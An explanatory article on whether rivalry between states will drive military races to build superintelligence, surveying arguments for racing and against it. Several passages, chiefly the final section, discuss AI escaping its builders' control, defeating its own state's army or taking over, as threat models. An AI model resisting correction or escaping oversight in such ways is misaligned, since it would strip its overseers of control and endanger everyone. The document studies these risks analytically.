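# Rivalry between states as a cause of military development of superhuman AI

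## The argument and the ideas behind it

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, would be AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. No such system exists yet. In one long-standing account of how it might come about, the main cause is rivalry between states, meaning governments with their own armed forces and no authority above them. On this account, states that fear one another hurry to build superintelligence for its military value, armed forces do much of the building, and the pressure continues as long as rival states exist. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed the idea for decades, but scholars of international relations came to it late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that their field has looked overwhelmingly at "narrow" AI, which works only within a specific domain.

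Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Superhuman AI would give its holder decisive force, a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. (The usual term is *decisive strategic advantage*.)
2. States cannot trust one another with that much force.
3. Each state therefore tries to be first.
4. States can outspend companies and other smaller actors, or take over their work.
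5. Military laboratories, meaning research bodies that armed forces or security agencies own or direct, therefore gain ground on everyone else.
6. One authority over the whole world, with a monopoly of military force, would have no rival to fear, and the motive would disappear. Until then it remains.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, came close to stating the whole argument. He wrote that "whoever builds the first AI can take over the world", and he expected the US military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook at some point, unless it was already ahead of them in secret. He quoted Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who thought that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they got serious. He also pointed out that the United States has no arms race within its borders because one government has a monopoly on military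 development, and that a world government would prevent arms races in the same way. Tomasik allowed that confiscation might not happen, because AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, or the developers might hide or move to a country that would shelter them. Governments might also only "partner closely with Google" rather than develop AI in a military laboratory.

Some of the argument's premises could be true while others are false. States could race and still leave companies to build the AI. A government could also seize a company's work for purely domestic reasons. A government that expects superhuman AI to give its rival decisive force has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is right.

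Predicting that states will race is different from advising them to. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the US-China case, separates several claims that writers usually treat as one. One is that the United States would be better off racing than following some other strategy. The United States could finish ahead of China without being better off, because a race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms.

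### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In international relations, *anarchy* means that no authority can enforce agreements between states, not that there is disorder. If a builder takes a client's money and walks off the job, the client can sue, and bailiffs and police can enforce the court's ruling. If the United States and China agreed to stop work on superintelligence and one of them secretly continued, no court could send officers into its data centres.

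Anarchy gives rise to the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) gives the example of a nuclear-armed state that digs deep shelters for its entire population. The shelters would kill nobody, but a state whose people could survive a nuclear strike has less reason to fear retaliation, so its rivals would take alarm and might well build more warheads. Gubrud thought that separate armed forces within reach of each other were enough to start an arms race, even between states with no quarrel.

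Research on superintelligence can likewise be defensive or offensive. A government may found a laboratory only to avoid falling behind, but to other states it will look much like one founded for conquest. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence would change the international system itself, since a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it headed.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

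*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI could play chess, plan a supply convoy and negotiate the fuel contract, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster can only play chess. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than an AGI. An AGI could replace the staff of a weapons laboratory, while a superintelligence might design weapons that the staff could not understand. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

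The argument connects rivalry between states to superhuman AI through the *intelligence explosion*, a rapid run of progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

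The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a stepwise argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He identified the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI is better than its maker by a constant ratio δ. After *n* generations capability has grown by a factor of δⁿ, so a hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations. With improvements of 10 per cent each time, that means 49 generations, which could be short if the machines work fast. But the result depends heavily on the thesis. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though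 he found proportionality plausible on the whole. He also noted that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

Two other obstacles on Chalmers's list bear directly on military rivalry. The first is that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, might not extend to others, such as waging war. In that case the premise about decisive force would fail even though the explosion happened. The second is that people might decide not to build superhuman AI, which Chalmers thought was the most likely reason an explosion would not occur. Rivalry between states matters so much to the subject because it makes that decision less likely.

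### Weapons, markets and superintelligence

Talk of an "AI race" covers at least three kinds of competition, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A race in AI weapons involves drones, autonomous vehicles, targeting software and similar systems. Tomasik saw one under way in 2013 and treated it separately from the race to general AI. Such weapons matter in battle, but Shulman and Armstrong, two researchers who took up Chalmers's analysis soon after it appeared, doubted that these weapons would much change the balance between leading militaries. A state slightly behind in drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

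In a commercial race, companies compete for customers and investment, so it could continue without hostile states, even under a world government. Tomasik thought it might be more dangerous than a race between states, because a dozen private developers could find it harder to compromise than a few governments would.

The winner of a race to superintelligence would gain faster research of every sort. Shulman and Armstrong imagined a state that runs an AI project on the model of the Manhattan Project, gains sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years, and uses the time to set off an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. If AI made research fifty times faster, to use an invented figure, a six-month lead would equal twenty-five years of work at the old pace. They argued that such a gap is much more likely than any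 single new weapon to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

A defence ministry that buys drone software is taking part in a weapons race, and a company that rushes out a new chatbot is taking part in a commercial race. Neither shows that a state is racing to build superintelligence, although the same chips and engineers may contribute to all three races.

### How the idea developed

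Good's paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and it tries to estimate what one would be worth. A writer named Carter had put the value of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, though he conceded that "the sign is uncertain", and he doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of one Keynes to build it. He considered whether the machine would make the human race redundant and whether it could feel pain. In that discussion, he did not consider what would follow if one country had the machine and another did not. Fear of a rival is an obvious reason to fund a machine that nobody would otherwise pay for, and later writers added it to the argument.

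Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added competition to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, and that competition would favour the less restrained version. His claim is about competitors in general, with armed forces as one example among several, and he gave no instance of a ban that had failed in this way.

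Gubrud put states and their armed forces at the centre of his argument. His main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves, but he thought most of his points also applied to advanced AI, with or without molecular manufacturing. His paper contains an early definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. He expected a race in molecular manufacturing to begin once success seemed achievable within, say, five years. Industry would be heavily involved, governments and militaries would coordinate, and military sponsors would fund much of the research in the United States.

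Gubrud did not believe that any state would gain a decisive lead. Rivals would be hurrying to catch up, and politicians would hesitate to attack a large nuclear arsenal. Yet he called the fear of such a lead "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect" an arms race in the new technology. That is a stronger position than it may look, because it survives the objection that decisive leads are unlikely. (His remedy was an integrated international security system, in effect a single regime for the globe.)

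The last of these early texts is a footnote by Chalmers about a discussion of the intelligence explosion he had with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Someone asked whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that an arms race might follow once governments understood the consequences, because from the American standpoint superhuman AI would be risky, but far riskier in Chinese hands.

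This is limited evidence. One conversation at an academy cannot show what the military as a whole thinks or what its doctrine is, and the group concluded that the military would not stop AI, which is a weaker claim than that it would rush to build it. Still, the participants were in or near the armed forces, and they reached the distrust premise without having to assume that the technology was safe.

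### AI in late 2026 and the main positions

The technology was hypothetical for most of this history, but it is much less so now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four months, and a new version in November 2026, which added much longer tasks, showed some capabilities still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models still lag in judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none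 of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Chalmers's question of whether gains in one ability carry over to the others therefore remains open.

AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic, a frontier company (a private firm that builds the most capable models of its time). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence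 that the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's reason, which was that the information could accelerate other AI developers, a concern that comes from the commercial race.

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive have shortened. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) also told readers of Defense One, which covers the US armed forces, that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year.

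Writers disagree about how rival states will respond to the prospect of superhuman military AI. Some expect them to race, because each would see coming second as too dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think that racing would defeat its own purpose, since a state in a hurry may be overtaken anyway, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Others believe that rivals can restrain one another through agreements and inspection, or through threats. Some doubt that any lead would last long enough to matter, because spies would steal the technology or rivals would find countermeasures.

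## The case that rival states will race to be first

People who expect a race argue that even a sensible government, responsible for its people's safety, could not risk letting a rival reach superintelligence first, though it might prefer that nobody built it at all.

The debate began when several writers called for laws to slow AI down. Enthusiasts for the technology replied, much as Vinge had, that competition would defeat such laws, and some pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how AI would differ from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong wrote two years later that a small head start could matter far more with AI than with nuclear weapons.

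### How a short lead becomes a large gap

Shulman and Armstrong argue that a head start grows because AI speeds up military research of every kind. Suppose State A is six months ahead of State B when A's AI begins to do research at ten times the normal pace, and B needs six more months to build similar AI. During those months, A makes five years of ordinary progress and B makes half a year's. Including its original six-month lead, A is now five years ahead. B can then speed up too, but as long as both work at the same pace, B stays five years behind in technology, even though it reaches each milestone only six months after A.

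The gap is the lead multiplied by the speed-up:

| Lead when the speed-up begins | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 1.7 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years | 200 years |

Only the column for a doubled pace resembles anything observed so far. That observation, from METR's study of Anthropic, was of progress in AI, not in weapons. At a doubled pace, a six-month lead equals one year of progress at the normal pace, and weapons one year newer would not disarm a nuclear-armed state.

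In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a guide to how many years of technological lead would be decisive in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

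Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arrived at a similar figure, guessing that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had stood 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He offered this as an argument by analogy and later acknowledged a serious mistake in his overall case, so the 30-year figure is only a tentative guess.

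If a lead must equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace to be decisive, a two-year lead is enough once research runs 10 to 15 times faster. A six-month lead needs a speed-up of 40 to 60 times, and a two-month lead needs 120 to 180 times. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the old pace. At that rate, a two-year lead would be decisive, but a two-month lead would equal only about two years of progress. He thinks "mere months" might be enough, but only if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

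The Gulf War also understates what a decisive advantage would require, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state could lose nearly all its missiles and still destroy several cities with the rest. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces before anyone noticed, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. All of this is conjecture. These weapons would also have to be manufactured after they were designed, so a lead in deployed weapons would come later than the lead in knowledge. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown obstacles could slow this down, but he doubts that they would protect armed forces that lack superintelligence for more than a few years.

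### Bostrom's leading project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the fullest account of how one project could pull ahead of the rest. Bostrom argues that whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to dominate the others.

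A takeoff of moderate speed can widen the leader's advantage. Suppose that takeoff lasts a year and that the leader enters it six months before its nearest rival. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until the AI reaches a crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its improvement. It then becomes strongly superintelligent in only three more months. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front reaches the top and starts downhill.

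A leader could then protect its position by keeping its results secret or sabotaging its competitors. Secrecy would be easier if an AI did the research, because foreign intelligence services would have no disgruntled researchers to bribe. Followers often catch up by copying, but one that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is copying. The leader could turn its advantage into force through hacking or new weapons, and might go on to establish a *singleton*, Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom allowed that the leading project might begin outside government, but he thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project they believed was close to takeoff.

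His conclusion depends heavily on speed. KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online discussion of this part of the book in *Superintelligence 7*, where Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires. Others objected that European diseases and local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. The same doubt applies to most lopsided victories, since better technology is rarely the winner's only advantage.

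### Fear of domination and the wish to dominate

Shulman and Armstrong give two motives for seeking a lead. States may not trust their rivals with complete power, or they may want to exploit that power themselves. Distrust alone is enough to support the argument that states will race.

Two states can each have a reason to race even if neither wants to conquer anyone. Each government has to guess the other's intentions, and doesn't know who will govern the other state in ten years. A state that trusts its rival too much can usually rearm, but a decisive lead for the rival would remove that chance. Each government therefore has a reason to be first, and its efforts make the other more worried. Aschenbrenner, among the writers on this subject most hostile to the Chinese government, also argues from uncertainty. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", he writes of China's Communist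 Party. He allows that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he is unwilling to rely on that.

Promises to share do not help much when states deeply distrust each other. Bostrom recounts that at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed to share the technology of the planned US missile shield with the Soviet Union. Reagan may have been sincere, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans were unwilling at the time to share even their milking technology.

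A project with no real competitor can still behave as though it were in a race if its sponsors think they have a rival. Bostrom points out that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one.

The United States was the only nuclear-armed state from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. This is some evidence that being able to conquer other states does not make a state want to. Bostrom thinks that the enormous damage a nuclear war would do also held the United States back, and that a larger technological lead would reduce that damage. A state that could disarm every other "at the press of a button", without killing anyone, would be much more tempted.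 Its rivals would have to plan for that temptation, whatever its leaders promised.

*Offensive realism*, a theory of international relations developed by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, holds that states under anarchy are never secure enough and so, as Snyder explains in *Mearsheimer's World*, constantly try to gain more power. Tinnirello applies this theory to AI and global hegemony in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019). He thinks it highly likely that states will use AI for war, and he contrasts this prospect with Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. An offensive realist would doubt that anyone could enforce that principle.

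*Defensive realism*, a milder theory than offensive realism, holds that states mainly want to survive and will settle for security if they can get it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race, attributes this assumption to advocates of one, because they usually argue that the United States must stop an adversary from gaining a decisive lead, not that it should seek hegemony. A race can start under either theory, but the theories differ over what could end it. A defensive state would stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped, while an offensive one would see the rival's restraint as a chance to pull ahead.

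Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to take the lead in superhuman AI and use that lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He means this as a defensive plan, but the Chinese government could reasonably read it as a plan for American domination.

### Racing towards a known danger

A government may hurry to build something even if it believes the result could kill everyone. Shulman and Armstrong explain this as a collective action problem. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. A state that stops work alone removes only one possible source of disaster. If its rival carries on, its people still face the risk of the rival's accident, or the rival's victory if there is no accident.

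Caution also has a price in speed. More computing power lets an AI think faster or run as many copies, but people cannot supervise in detail work that happens at that pace or on that scale. Shulman and Armstrong add that the states with the most optimistic view of the risks, or the most cavalier attitude towards them, would be likelier to take the lead. The least worried government would then set the pace for the rest. (How the balance works out when the odds of disaster and of victory have numbers attached is a matter for game theory.)

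History offers little evidence of whether leaders would accept such a gamble. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all human life. Their calculations showed this was extremely unlikely, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a real risk of ending the world in order to get the bomb.

Some people close to the armed forces now accept both that superhuman AI is dangerous and that their side must race to build it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, opens with an imagined war in 2030. An American AGI takes complete control of US defences, a Chinese AGI responds within twelve hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. Humanity is returned to seventeenth-century conditions, and neither side is sure who won.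 Zweibelson still wants the "Free World" to win the AGI race, as well as to avert the risks that would remain for any winner. This is one author's view and not military doctrine.

Those who expect a race doubt that a treaty to prevent it would hold. Shulman and Armstrong observe that a state can be punished after breaking a nuclear treaty, but one that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish by the time anyone finds out. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument by contrasting AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither could have gained much by cheating, because a few hundred extra warheads would not have stopped the other from retaliating. A small violation of an AI treaty, however, could give a state a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough.

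Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, takes the same position. He rejects both an AI safety treaty with China and a pause in development, arguing that they need universal compliance and that states can easily hide or falsify software and training data. His evidence comes mostly from drone warfare in Ukraine and Iran, where the parts are cheap and anyone can download the models. This evidence applies less well to superintelligence if building it requires enormous data centres. Aschenbrenner himself expects the largest to draw 100 gigawatts, and a state would find it hard to hide a power supply of that size.

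### The argument for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner predicts a race and argues that democracies should win it. His political reason is that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings because they depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robotic forces built for perfect obedience would follow every order, and a dictator could use AI to monitor every citizen for signs of dissent. He prefers democracies more for their ability to discover and correct their mistakes than for their values.

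His other reason is safety, and it answers the objection that anyone worried about superintelligence ought to slow down. A state with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by devoting much of its computing power to keeping AI under control, and still be ahead. If it starts two years ahead and pauses for six months, it remains eighteen months ahead, which at ten times the normal pace is worth fifteen years of ordinary progress instead of twenty. A state two months ahead that took the same pause would end up four months behind.

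Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some states a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those states could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" on the later steps. Kokotajlo similarly hoped that a leading project might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that they could not win. They would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

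The pro-race position has a real answer on safety, but it works only for a leader that is well ahead and knows it. Aschenbrenner says that a state two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly race "no holds barred". He also thought, in 2024, that security at American AI companies was so weak that China could steal their key algorithms or the finished systems. By his own account, the United States was not on course to have the comfortable lead his plan requires, which is why he gives so much attention to tightening security at the laboratories.

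### What has to be true

The argument that states will race rests on four conditions:

1. Superintelligence would bring a sudden leap in military power, large enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, or at least leaders believe that it would.
2. Leaders realise this before somebody has already won.
3. States have some idea of who is ahead.
4. A state that is behind has no dependable way to stop the leader.

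States will race to build superintelligence only if they recognise its value, and they could easily fail to. In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects. He noted how hard it had been to interest Franklin Roosevelt in the atomic bomb. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even when the Manhattan Project was running at full scale. Governments seem more likely to recognise the value of superintelligence now that the heads of AI companies talk openly about it, but they may still not act.

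Knowing who is ahead matters more for getting out of a race than for starting one. A government that doesn't know whether it is ahead will tend to assume it is behind and hurry. To do what Aschenbrenner recommends, a government needs good information, because it cannot safely give up six months of a lead it may not have.

The fourth condition matters more. If a lagging state could reliably halt the leader's project by threats or force, there would be much less to gain from coming first or to lose from coming second. Katzke and Futerman note that other states could interfere if they saw early on that a project was going to produce a decisive advantage. Those who expect a race can reply that no government would want to stake its survival on sabotage that might fail, so it would run its own programme as insurance. That seems right, though a state confident that it could interfere would have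 less need to hurry.

The case for a race depends mostly on the assumption that AI would bring a sudden leap in military power. Katzke and Futerman point out that if the improvement were gradual, rivals could build their own systems and keep rough parity. RAND describes two schools of thought. One expects early advantages in AGI to erode as rivals invest and imitate, as happened with earlier technologies, and the other thinks a leader might entrench itself permanently. RAND finds that both sides often rely on intuition. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, raises the possibility that AGI would mainly put destructive power into more hands rather than give one state command over the rest. If leaders came to expect that AGI's advantages would erode or spread widely, they would still compete over AI, as they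 do over jet engines and satellites, but they would no longer have to assume that coming second meant losing their independence.

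## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing while assuming that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. To gain from racing, they say, a state would have to finish its project without provoking a war, keep control of the AI afterwards, and remain the kind of state it set out to protect. The beliefs that make a race look necessary also make each of these steps more dangerous, a problem they call the "Manhattan trap".

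Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing would be a mistake even for the likely winner. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, point out in an October 2026 paper that states in earlier arms races also risked being overtaken or provoking a war. The danger of losing control is new, because no earlier weapon could escape the people who built it.

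### Being overtaken

At most one state can win a race, and it may not be the one that started it. If an American push for superintelligence frightens China into a push it would not otherwise have made, the United States has created a stronger competitor for itself. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* cites the atomic bomb as a precedent, since the Soviet Union hurried to build its own after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy estimated the odds of war at between one in three and even.

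Supporters of racing can answer that a lead in AI, unlike a lead in bombs, may widen by itself, but that would require a fast intelligence explosion. *Counter considerations* warns that without one, the result could resemble the Cold War, with more destructive weapons on both sides, neither side able to disarm the other, and proxy wars that might spread. An AI could also be capable of wrecking civilisation but useless for imposing one state's will on another, in which case both states would have taken the risks of racing without either being able to win.

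### Preventive war

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later, not because anyone is about to attack it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, whose *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant state fears decline and strikes while it is still ahead. Germany in 1914 is one of Copeland's main cases. It had the strongest army in Europe, but its leaders expected Russia to overtake it within a few years. A rival's superintelligence might cause a steeper decline within months.

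Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to nuclear-armed states, which protect themselves by being able to retaliate. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritise weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would be tempted to launch one. An AI project expected to make such weapons vulnerable would threaten every other nuclear state, and the project's data centres and chip factories would become targets. Other states would have to attack before the AI was finished, because by assumption nobody could resist it afterwards.

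The attacker would not have to start with nuclear weapons. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman think this makes an attack more likely, since it would seem less certain to bring nuclear retaliation. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could instead discourage everyone from racing, an idea that belongs with the case for mutual restraint.)

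Could a state race without running this risk? Katzke and Futerman consider three ways and reject them all:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat them.
- It might keep the project secret. But rivals could watch its construction sites, power use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. That would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

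Better security would not solve the problem either. If spies can steal the AI, the rival keeps pace with little effort, as the Soviet Union did in part by spying on the Manhattan Project. If spies can't steal it, the rival has more reason to attack. Moving everything to one well-guarded site would make theft harder but would also let an enemy destroy the whole project in one strike.

This list omits the possibility that a rival might understand what was happening and expect to lose, but still not dare to attack a state that already has working nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders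 may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over something that looked harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

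The pressure to attack therefore depends largely on what leaders believe. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes a later version of the RAND study, which lists four things that affect this pressure: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first, which is what people who want to race believe. So the low estimate is less reassuring to someone who thinks that coming second means subjugation than to a sceptic about superintelligence.

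Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This suggests that the danger of war would continue after one state had won the race, which is an argument against racing. But it also gives states a reason to race, because the winner might attack those that come second.

Some argue that reaching AGI sooner could make war less likely. In Perry World House's collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, and that shortening it could stabilize relations between rivals. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that unrestrained competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument works best if the arrival of AGI makes the balance of power clear and tolerable to the loser. If it instead makes clear that the loser will soon be helpless, moving faster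 only gives the rivals less time to negotiate.

Making an attack less worthwhile might be safer. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends spreading AI work over many hardened data centres, so that no single strike could stop it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI industry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however fast the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

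### Taiwan and nuclear forces

Chip factories are much harder to disperse than data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, notes that Taiwan does most of the world's fabrication and packaging of AI chips, and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. China claims Taiwan as its territory. A Chinese government that feared losing the race could hold back the American effort by cutting off the island, without attacking anything in the United States. Doing so would also hurt China's own chip supply, which might restrain it. Rendall and colleagues do not predict an invasion, but they think a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

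A race could also cause a nuclear war that neither government wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways this could happen. Swarms of autonomous weapons could knock out a state's command centres, or could do so much damage, without crossing any obvious nuclear red line, that the state threatened to escalate. AI could find a state's hidden submarines and missiles, and the state might feel it had to fire early or lose them. AI advice could speed up military decisions so much that leaders had no time to call each other on a hotline. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

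This argument does not depend on AI being able to destroy a nuclear arsenal, which is a separate dispute. After workshops on AI and nuclear war some years ago, RAND concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think AI can do as on what it can actually do. Governments can photograph missile silos from space and count them, but they have no comparable way to measure a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could go to war, each believing it would probably win.

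### Less time to keep control

Losing control of an AI means being unable to stop or correct it when it does something its makers did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that anyone who believes AI would give a state a decisive advantage should worry about it more. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its own state's army. To be decisive, it would also have to beat rival AI systems that might be only a little behind, as well as today's armed forces. That probably requires a very rapid gain in ability, and methods that controlled a weaker AI may fail on a vastly more capable one.

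Racing also cuts the time for testing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Suppose that a new model normally appears every twelve months and that thorough safety tests take eight months. At double speed, the next model arrives after six months, before the tests on the old one are finished. Tests are also of little use if the developer will not stop when the results are bad, and a government that expects its rival to overtake it during a pause will be tempted to carry on.

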